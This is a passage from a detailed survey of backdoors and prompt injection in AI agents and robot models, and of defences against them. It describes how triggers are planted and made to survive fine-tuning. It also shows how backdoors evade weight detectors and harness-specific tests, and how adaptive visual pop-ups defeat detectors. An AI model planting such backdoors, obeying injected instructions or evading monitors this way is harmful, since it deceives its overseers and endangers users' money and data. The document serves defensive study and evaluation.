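0.5 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 25%

and at the lower rate about 17%. On tasks like those in the training data, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time at either rate. On unfamiliar code repositories, it succeeded 33 to 63% of the time at the lower rate and 84 to 95% at the higher one. A backdoor in a long coding task therefore seems to need much more poison than the leaks in τ-Bench did, although the attacker here controls the whole training set and can easily supply it.

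Without the acknowledgement in the reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could probably catch this version of the attack. But Syros and colleagues describe work by Severi and colleagues, who trained a model to produce attacker-chosen outputs while its reasoning appeared harmless.

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at coding, which might have discouraged people from using them. A short period of reinforcement learning restored much of the lost performance without weakening the attack, but less than the paper's summary implies. The 4-billion-parameter model recovered from 24.1% to 35.6% on TerminalBench-Lite, above its clean baseline of 31.0%. The larger model scored 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, below its clean baseline of 54.3%. Its scores are higher when the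 researchers exclude runs that timed out, but users would notice timeouts too.

The attack also worked in harnesses that the training data did not cover. In Claude Code, whose format the recordings used, the malicious call succeeded 97% and 91% of the time. It succeeded 74% and 77% of the time in Pi, and 37% and 63% of the time in Codex, where the model had to write terminal commands in a different form.

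An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. The researchers trained a version to act only when the trigger was present and a tool specific to Claude Code was available. It succeeded 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. When they removed the tool or switched to Pi, it never succeeded. A developer who tested this model in the wrong harness would therefore miss the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

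### Add-ons that contain a model

Agents such as OpenClaw can install "skills", packages of instructions and code for a particular kind of task. Some skills include their own small model, so a backdoor can enter the system even if the agent's main model is clean.

In *BADSKILL*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) built skills of this kind for tasks such as summarising text and converting units. The skill's model takes the settings of each request as input and selects either the normal code or a hidden branch. The trigger is a combination of settings, usually two or three, that each look ordinary. The training data includes examples that match all but one of these settings, so that the model learns to run the hidden branch only when all of them match.

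In eight models with up to 7.1 billion parameters, the hidden branch ran on 97.5 to 99.5% of requests containing the trigger. Accuracy on other requests fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Typing errors in 10% of the text reduced attack success on one model from 98.9% to 80.7%, so the trigger did not depend on exact wording.

These high rates are not very surprising, because recognising a combination of settings is easy for a classifier. The 91.7% success rate with only 3% poison also matters less than it would elsewhere, since the attacker trains the model and can use any amount. More importantly, reading the skill's code would not reveal when the hidden branch runs, though a reviewer might still find the branch and ask what it was for. Tie and colleagues used a simulated environment and a harmless payload that wrote a marker file, and they tested no defences.

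### Objects and scenes as triggers

In a vision-language-action model, the trigger for a backdoor can be something the robot sees. The survey of embodied agents by Liu and colleagues distinguishes where an attacker plants a backdoor from what later triggers it. A robot may have a backdoor from its training data but misbehave only when a certain mug is on the table. A better camera would not help, just as it would not help with a sign that the robot should not obey. A filter for suspicious images would not help much either, because the mug is ordinary.

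An object is harder for a model to learn as a trigger than a fixed string, because a robot sees the object from many angles. *BEAT* (2025) addresses this by training the model on contrasting frames with and without the object. In *BadVLA* (2025), objects such as a mug or a red stick made a robot arm take detours and move irregularly when it was supposed to put a tin of soup in a basket.

Other attacks aim to cause a particular action. *AttackVLA* (2025) includes a backdoor that requires both a certain object in view and a certain phrase in the instruction. Together, these trigger a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses triggers that could already be part of the scene, such as a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a watch. The victim may then supply the trigger without any further action by the attacker, as with a company name in a file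 path.

### A robot backdoor that survives fine-tuning

Robot owners usually fine-tune a published model on their own robot and tasks, which can erase a backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, designed an attack called INFUSE to survive this step. They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. One of their three measures was the average change per parameter:

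*D*ᵢ = (1/*N*ᵢ) Σ |θ_after − θ_before|

where *N*ᵢ is the number of parameters in part *i*. The image encoder and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. The researchers therefore froze the parts that change most and trained the backdoor into the stable ones, using demonstrations with an object such as a blue mug as the trigger. They then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data, as an owner would.

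They calculated attack success from the share of tasks that the robot completed:

success = (1 − *S*_trigger / *C*_trigger) × (*S*_normal / *C*_normal)

Here *S* is the attacked model's completion rate and *C* is a clean model's, each measured with and without the trigger in view. The first factor is high if the trigger makes the robot fail, and the second is high if the robot otherwise works normally. In one set of simulated tasks, the attacked model completed 2.0% of them with the trigger and 95.6% without it, while the clean model completed 96.2% and 96.9%. The result is (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or 96.6%.

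| Test after clean fine-tuning | INFUSE (%) | BadVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulation) | 95.3 | 31.7 |
| SimplerEnv (simulation) | 91.7 | 39.4 |
| Real robot arm | 79.8 | 36.6 |

The formula counts any failure when the trigger is present as a success for the attacker, whether or not the robot performed the action the attacker wanted. The table therefore shows that the mug still disrupted the robot after fine-tuning, but not how precisely an attacker could steer it.

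The comparison with BadVLA is also somewhat unfair, because that attack assumed some influence over the owner's fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues chose the stable parts partly by fine-tuning on the same four sets of LIBERO tasks they later used to test persistence. This evidence doesn't fully support their claim that the backdoor survives "arbitrary" fine-tuning. Still, given the results on SimplerEnv and the real arm, ordinary fine-tuning is probably an unreliable way to remove a backdoor from a robot model.

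Attempts to remove a backdoor from a language model can also fail. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used an agent to write natural-looking poisoned examples for chat tasks, such as recommending a certain brand. Standard removal methods, including clean fine-tuning and pruning, often left the attack success rate above 60%.

### Testing the weights

A developer who can't remove a backdoor may at least want to detect it. Watch the Weights, one method for doing so, compares a fine-tuned model with its base model:

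Δ*W* = *W*_fine-tuned − *W*_base

It breaks this difference down into a few main directions and measures how strongly the model's activations line up with them on clean examples. It then flags any request that falls outside the normal range. Boisvert and colleagues tested it on their backdoored models, and it caught every triggered request. But it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, so an alarm did little to distinguish triggered requests from harmless ones.

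The choice of clean examples caused much of the problem. For τ-Bench, most of them came from a general collection of tool calls, so genuine airline tasks looked abnormal by comparison. The method might do better with examples that closely match the agent's work, but a developer would need to collect new ones whenever that work changed.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it by keeping the backdoor out of some layers and filling those layers with other changes, even random noise. The method then found the trigger in 0 of 16 cases, and with noise the backdoor still worked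 every time.

Identifying the trigger in a model known to have a backdoor is also easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar model has one. A ranking always puts some token first, even for a clean model, so a developer needs to know how suspicious the top token looks in clean models.

### Testing activations and behaviour

Other detectors look for unusual activations while the model is running. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

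distance = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ))

where *h* is the activation for the current input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of activations for clean inputs. It measures how far the input is from normal while allowing for directions in which activations naturally vary a lot.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares detectors of this kind on three increasingly difficult backdoors. One responds to a fixed marker modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, another responds to a biography that identifies the user as a software engineer, and the third is in a model trained to evade tests of its activations. The study scores detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. AUROC helps compare methods, but a developer also has to choose a threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC may still raise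 too many false alarms at that threshold.

Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem when triggers are rare. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 5.2 to 7.6% on clean language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Suppose a detector for agents had a rate of 5.2% and caught every trigger. If one request in 1,000 contained a trigger, it would raise about 52 false alarms for each real one. A developer might accept that if an alarm only led to a quick automatic check, but not if it stopped the agent.

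Behaviour tests can find a backdoor that sometimes activates by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models to leak data through tool calls when a user's request contained certain words. The attack succeeded over 94% of the time, but models with two- or three-word triggers also activated by accident on 0.1 to 0.3% of ordinary requests. At a rate of 0.2%, 1,000 independent test requests would have about an 86% chance of producing at least one accidental leak. A developer would need to inspect the tool calls to notice it, because the models' scores on a standard chat benchmark fell by less than 1%.

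This would rarely work against the coding backdoors that Syros and colleagues built. In 11 of the 12 main combinations of model, payload and poisoning rate, the malicious call never appeared in tests without the trigger.

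## Defences and how they fare against attackers who adapt

Most of the defences described so far protect a single channel. CADV separates voices, TrustRAG compares retrieved passages, corpus filters clean pretraining text, and Edictum blocks forbidden tool calls. An agent that reads receipts, speech, web pages and tool results also needs protection that works whichever channel an attack comes through. Developers can screen what the agent reads, train the model not to obey instructions found in data, or design the system so that a deceived model can do little harm.

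### Detectors and action guards

A detector is a classifier that estimates how likely an input is to contain an attack. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program stops the agent. Developers run such classifiers on a model's inputs, outputs and internal activations, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

WARD, a small vision-language model, checks a web page using its screenshot, its HTML and the user's task. SnapGuard combines statistics of the screenshot with a search for phrases that request an action. DeAction examines each action the agent proposes and blocks those that don't serve the user's goal. In the office, a detector would examine the photographed receipt, while a guard like DeAction would examine the payment call.

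A detector works only on the kinds of input it can process, so one built for typed text offers little protection against attacks delivered through a photograph or a voice. A guard that checks the agent's actions depends less on the type of input, because any attack has to end in an action. But the guard DeAction also takes the screenshot as input, so the same page can mislead both the agent and the guard.

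Screening also takes time. Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, say that checks on a remote server often add more than half a second. Their design for browser agents has three layers:

1. A filter in the browser looks for text that the page's code contains but a person can't see. This takes about 0.02 milliseconds.
2. A larger model in the cloud looks for manipulation in the remaining text. The reported speed difference of about 17,000 times implies roughly 340 milliseconds for this step.
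3. Fixed rules check where each request goes and what type it is. If the user asked only for information, the rules block requests that would change or delete something.

The local filter alone missed 86.9% of attacks that relied on meaning rather than hidden text, so most of them still need the slow check. With all three layers, attacks succeeded 0.88% of the time in a fixed test and 0.67% in an adaptive one. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the fixed attacks, so the lower rate suggests the adaptive test was weak. The local filter also would not work on a photographed receipt, which has no code to compare with its appearance.

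### AdaptiveVPI and the hidden destination of a button

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well such defences work when the attacker knows about them. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes to make 180 pages for computer-use agents and another 180 for browser-use agents. The pop-ups imitate routine notices, such as a security check or a request to sign in. Their buttons start a download or lead to a fake sign-in form or permission page. The researchers used harmless files and local copies of the sites.

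A pop-up in this benchmark never states what the attacker wants. The harm lies in the button's destination, which the page's HTML specifies and the screenshot doesn't show. Two pages can therefore look identical although one button leads to the real site and the other to the attacker's. If a detector computes a score *D* from only the screenshot *x* and the user's task *g*, then

*D*(*x*_safe, *g*) = *D*(*x*_malicious, *g*) whenever *x*_safe = *x*_malicious

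On such pairs, the detector's false alarm rate equals its detection rate, and training cannot change that. The agent lacks the same information as the detector, since a computer-use agent receives only the screenshot, and the browser-use agent in this test received each button's label and role but not its destination.

The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its code or weights. A language model revised each page in up to ten rounds, using the defence's feedback. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful step before the defence intervened. The benchmark also covers defences that only add text to the agent's prompt, either a warning or, in a method called ICD, worked examples of cautious reasoning.

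The table shows the compromise rate for some of the defences. The averages for fixed pages follow from the published rates.

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed pages (%) | Browser-use, adaptive (%) | Computer-use, fixed pages (%) | Computer-use, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | | 92.0 | |
| WARD-2B | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
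| ICD | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| Warning from the WASP benchmark | 93.7 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| Average of all defences | 81.4 | 91.99 | 78.2 | 91.87 |

The adaptive averages cover 11 defence configurations for browser-use agents and 10 for computer-use agents. These averages overstate the effect of adaptation, because most of the defences had already failed on the fixed pages. Adaptation mattered mainly for SnapGuard and, on computer-use agents, for DeAction and ICD. Several of the same defences reduced attack success to nearly zero on an older benchmark's pop-ups, which stated their malicious aim openly, but they rarely detected requests that were merely misleading.

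The rates probably don't apply to the strongest commercial agents, because the main agent tested was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Pages optimised against it also compromised two other open models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, between 84% and 95% of the time on average, but the researchers had selected pages that worked on the first model. In text-based tests by Hofer and colleagues, the best attack succeeded nearly ten times as often on a small open model as on GPT-5. The criterion for fake sign-in forms was also generous, since typing any text counted as a compromise.

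Some of the defences' designers could fairly object that they never claimed to stop the kind of attack AdaptiveVPI tests. WARD's designers hardened it against attackers who adapt their wording, but not against this kind of page. DeAction's designers had not considered attacks tailored to it, and Zhang and colleagues replaced its original guard model with Qwen3-VL-8B, which may have weakened it.

### What better detection cost

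None of the detectors raised an alarm in 60 runs on harmless pages. DeAction, the best defence for browser-use agents, interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs with those agents and 5 of 60 with computer-use agents.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their attack pages. The compromise rate fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser-use agents. An agent that stops at most ordinary pop-ups would be little use on the web. The 0% rate was also measured on fixed pages, so an attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might still get through.

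A program could avoid this trade-off by reading the button's destination from the HTML and comparing it with a list of permitted sites. Lan and Kaul's third layer does something similar, but their prototype intercepts two functions that scripts use to send requests, so it misses ordinary links, which use neither. A complete check would have to cover links, downloads and redirects.

Text-based defences share this weakness. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 text-based defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, many of which had looked robust against fixed attacks. They used gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration. Zhan and colleagues also bypassed all eight defences they tested against indirect injection. These results are a reason to combine detectors with other defences, since a detector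 may still stop careless attackers and make careful ones work harder.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Developers also try to make the model itself resistant. Suppose *q* is the user's request, *d* is a document and *d*′ is the same document with an injection. Ideally, training would make the model's next action *a* equally likely in both cases:

*p*(*a* | *q*, *d*′) ≈ *p*(*a* | *q*, *d*)

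The model could still use facts from the document, but a command in it would have no effect.

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-Red and several defender models learn together, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail. A defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. OpenAI has used the resulting attacks to train every production model since GPT-5.3.

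GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of unfamiliar scenarios, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. It also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, cutting one item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. Training against such attacks appears to help. Fake reasoning that imitates the model's own reasoning fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but it fooled GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

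GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. That figure is weak evidence of how the model would fare against new attackers, because OpenAI had trained the model against GPT-Red.

It is doubtful that the training carries over to images. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 this way, yet the simulated OpenClaw attack usually succeeded against it once the attacker could add an image. This result is a reason to test each channel separately, although it didn't come from a clean comparison of channels.

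OpenAI says that, in its own tests, the training did not lower its models' capability scores or make them refuse more harmless requests. Developers would not want a model to ignore every instruction it finds in data, because users sometimes delegate authority to a document. For example, an employee may ask the office assistant to follow the steps in a manual or do what a manager's email requests.

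### Developers' figures for 2026

Anthropic's published figures show large differences between channels. The table gives attack success rates with the model alone and with additional safeguards.

| Model | Setting | How the rate was measured | Model alone (%) | With safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Share of attacks, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0 | 1.4 |
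| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | One attempt | 17.8 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | Share of 148 environments | 80.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | One attempt | 0.4 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | Share of 148 environments | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 3.7 | 0.0 |

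The figures for Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model included for comparison, come from Anthropic. VentureBeat reports the coding and computer-use results for Opus 4.6. The other Opus 4.6 figures and the Mythos Preview figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's results. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the results for Opus 5.

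The difference between coding and computer use for Opus 4.6 is consistent with screens being a weaker channel than text, but the two settings also differ in tasks and tools. Mythos Preview failed so rarely in computer use that any remaining gap between channels must be small on these tests.

The browser rates don't form a single trend because they measure different things. The rates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview match whole numbers of environments out of 148. No whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives 3.7%, so the rate for Opus 5 must be a share of something else, perhaps individual attempts. The rates therefore don't show that Opus 4.6 was ten times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5, or that Opus 5 was worse than Mythos Preview.

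Opus 5's safeguards are probes that check what the model reads and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions. With them in place, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats as a possible solution. But if 2.3% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. Attackers may also find new methods. The Space Lab notes that Anthropic still calls prompt injection an active problem.

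Anthropic says Opus 5's largest safety gains for agents were in resisting injections in coding, computer use and browser use.

OpenAI reports results for direct and indirect injection, but not for each channel. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates for indirect injection of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks is the relevant figure for an assistant that reads other people's receipts.

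Such figures are hard to compare between companies. VentureBeat set out what four developers disclosed in spring 2026. Anthropic used outside benchmarks and its own browser test, OpenAI used an internal test of connected services, and Meta published no equivalent report for its open models.

### Tests by outside organisations

Gray Swan, a security company, runs the same attacks on models from several developers. Its test of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios produced the rates given earlier for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. In the same test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. If the attempts were independent, the 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol would correspond to about 1.5% per attempt, which is much higher than the 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct attacks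 and closer to OpenAI's own rate for indirect attacks.

In a later round, attack success varied widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so they don't end up in training data. The company says it pays for these evaluations itself, though it also works with several of the developers it rates.

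People who can keep trying do better than a fixed set of attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in the UK and US, in which people tried to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says that 464 people made over 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded at least once against each.

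*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) reports much worse results. It tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for a company that sells AI security, so they have an interest in the result. But the developers have an interest too, and the difference in results may reflect harder scenarios or a broader definition of failure.

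### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Even a failure rate of 2% is too high if an attacker can try thousands of times and each success moves money. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, takes a different approach, in which the attacker may deceive a model but can't change what the system does next. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as an extension of the "dual LLM" pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In the office assistant, it could work like this:

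1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the list of tools, but not the receipt. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the amount on the receipt, finds the limit for taxis, pays the employee if the amount is within the limit and sends an email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs this program.
3. When the program needs the amount, the interpreter gives the photograph to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools. It can only return a value.
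4. The interpreter labels the value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of all the arguments against the office's policies. If a policy forbids the call, the interpreter doesn't make it.

Suppose a supplier has printed on the receipt an instruction to pay another account. The instruction may well mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't make a payment. The planning model never reads the receipt, so the program still contains only one payment, to the employee.

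Willison's pattern already achieves this much, but it doesn't protect the data that flows through a fixed plan. If an employee asks the assistant to email a report to the address in a document, an attacker can change the address without changing the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient as its example of what CaMeL's labels prevent.

Labels have to survive when the program combines values. The usual rule in this kind of system is that a new value *c*, made from *a* and *b*, inherits every source but keeps only the readers that both values allow:

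sources(*c*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

Suppose the employee and the finance department may read the receipt, but only the finance department and a colleague may read that colleague's bank details. A message that contains both may go only to the finance department. The interpreter would block an email sending both to the employee or to an attacker, however natural the email looked.

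### What CaMeL leaves open

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections, with comparable task performance, in AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Hofer and colleagues also used. This is a strong result, but AgentDojo's attacks are text. The Frontier Model Forum calls CaMeL's guarantees deterministic because they come from the interpreter rather than a model's judgement. The interpreter does enforce a policy deterministically, but the policy can still be wrong or incomplete.

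*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that the plans are written in a form of Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. *CaMeLoT* tries to address this by checking plans before they run, using temporal logic, a formal way to describe the order of events.

CaMeL also can't check whether data is true. The instruction on the receipt could make the quarantined model report a fare of £60 instead of £24, and if the limit is £60, the payment goes through. A forged receipt would achieve the same against a human clerk, so CaMeL reduces the attack to ordinary expense fraud of at most £60 per claim. A false limit in the policy archive would do more harm, unless the office accepts limits only from pages with a trusted source.

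For photographs, the design should work as well as for text, because a label depends on how data arrived and not on what it looks like. Two other channels cause trouble:

- Speech can corrupt the trusted request itself. The planning model may take a stranger's words for the employee's and write an extra payment into the plan.
- A screenshot is a single image, so the interpreter can only label all of it as untrusted, although the agent needs it to choose where to click.

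Malicious tool descriptions remain a problem too, because the planning model reads them before the interpreter has anything to label.

How much usefulness the agent loses depends on the task. A refund follows the same steps each time, so a planning model can write them down without seeing the receipt. It can't plan ahead for a request to handle whatever is in the inbox, because the emails determine the steps. A computer-use agent has the same difficulty at every click. The office also has to write and update policies for its tools, and each call to the quarantined model adds some delay.

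*Operationalizing CaMeL* presents the design as an addition to sandboxes and filters rather than a replacement, and recommends it especially to companies that can't retrain the models they use.

### Least privilege and sandboxing

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The office assistant needs to pay only employees and email only colleagues. If the payment system accepts only accounts in the staff directory, it rejects the transfer even when the model obeys the instruction on the receipt.

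Limits of this kind let a designer calculate the worst-case loss without knowing how often attacks succeed. If the system allows at most *n* payments per day of at most *m* each, the daily loss can't exceed *nm*. For example, a daily limit of three refunds of up to £60 for each employee caps the loss at £180 per employee per day.

A sandbox limits what the agent's program can reach. For example, the office could run the assistant in an isolated environment where it can read only one folder and contact only two approved servers. The Frontier Model Forum describes related measures. Some developers let users grant access to sensitive data for one task only, or let an agent browse while logged out, so that it has no credentials to misuse. Others stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already public, because an attacker can hide stolen data in a custom address.

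The Forum also mentions a proposal to forbid any agent from combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication. The office assistant could comply if its access to external email were removed. But some agents need all three to do their job. A customer service assistant, for example, has to read strangers' messages, look up accounts and reply.

These limits work for every channel because they apply to the agent's actions, not its inputs. They don't help when the attack uses a permission that the agent needs. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out, if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out secrets in a plausible message.

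Permissions also tend to grow. An agent that updates a calendar from an inbox every morning, for example, needs lasting access to both. The Forum suggests granting permissions only when a task requires them and revoking them afterwards, but acknowledges that this makes recurring tasks less convenient.

### Asking the user

Another option is to ask a person to approve any action that is costly or hard to undo. This can catch an attack through any channel, provided the person sees what the agent is about to do. The program should therefore build the question from the tool call and, for a payment, show the real payee and amount. If the model writes the question and has been deceived, it may describe the payment as a taxi refund.

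People get tired of being asked to approve an agent's actions. If an employee had to review 50 actions a day and one in 10,000 was malicious, they would see a malicious one about once every 200 working days. It's unrealistic to expect them to read every request carefully. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through such requests, leaving only an illusion of oversight. It adds that checking each output is impractical when many agents work in parallel.

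Asking the user fewer questions would probably be safer. If fixed limits already cover routine refunds, the assistant can ask only about unusual cases, such as a new payee or an amount above the limit. Each question should also include the information that the screen hides. The pop-ups from AdaptiveVPI may mislead a person as easily as the agent, but the person would be more likely to notice the deception if the program showed the address behind the button.

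### When the model itself has a backdoor

A backdoor can get past defences that look for instructions. When the trigger is a company's name in a file path or a mug on a table, the input contains no command for an injection detector to find. Training a model to ignore commands in data doesn't address such a trigger either. In the experiments on poisoned pretraining and fine-tuning, backdoors survived later safety training and reinforcement learning that never showed the model the trigger.

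Defences that examine actions have a better chance against backdoored models. A payment limit or a list of permitted addresses applies whether the model is backdoored or deceived. Guards that rely on a model's judgement are less certain to work. The two guardrails that Boisvert and colleagues ran on their backdoored agents stopped few attacks or none. A guard built on the same model as the agent, as in the AdaptiveVPI tests, might have the same backdoor.

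The effect of a backdoor on CaMeL should depend on which model has it and where the trigger appears, although this seems to be untested. A backdoored quarantined model could only return false values. A backdoored planning model would be much more dangerous if the trigger were in the employee's request. It could write the attacker's address into the plan, and the interpreter might then treat that address as the employee's choice. A policy that accepts payees only from the staff directory would still block the payment, because it applies even to addresses that come from the plan.
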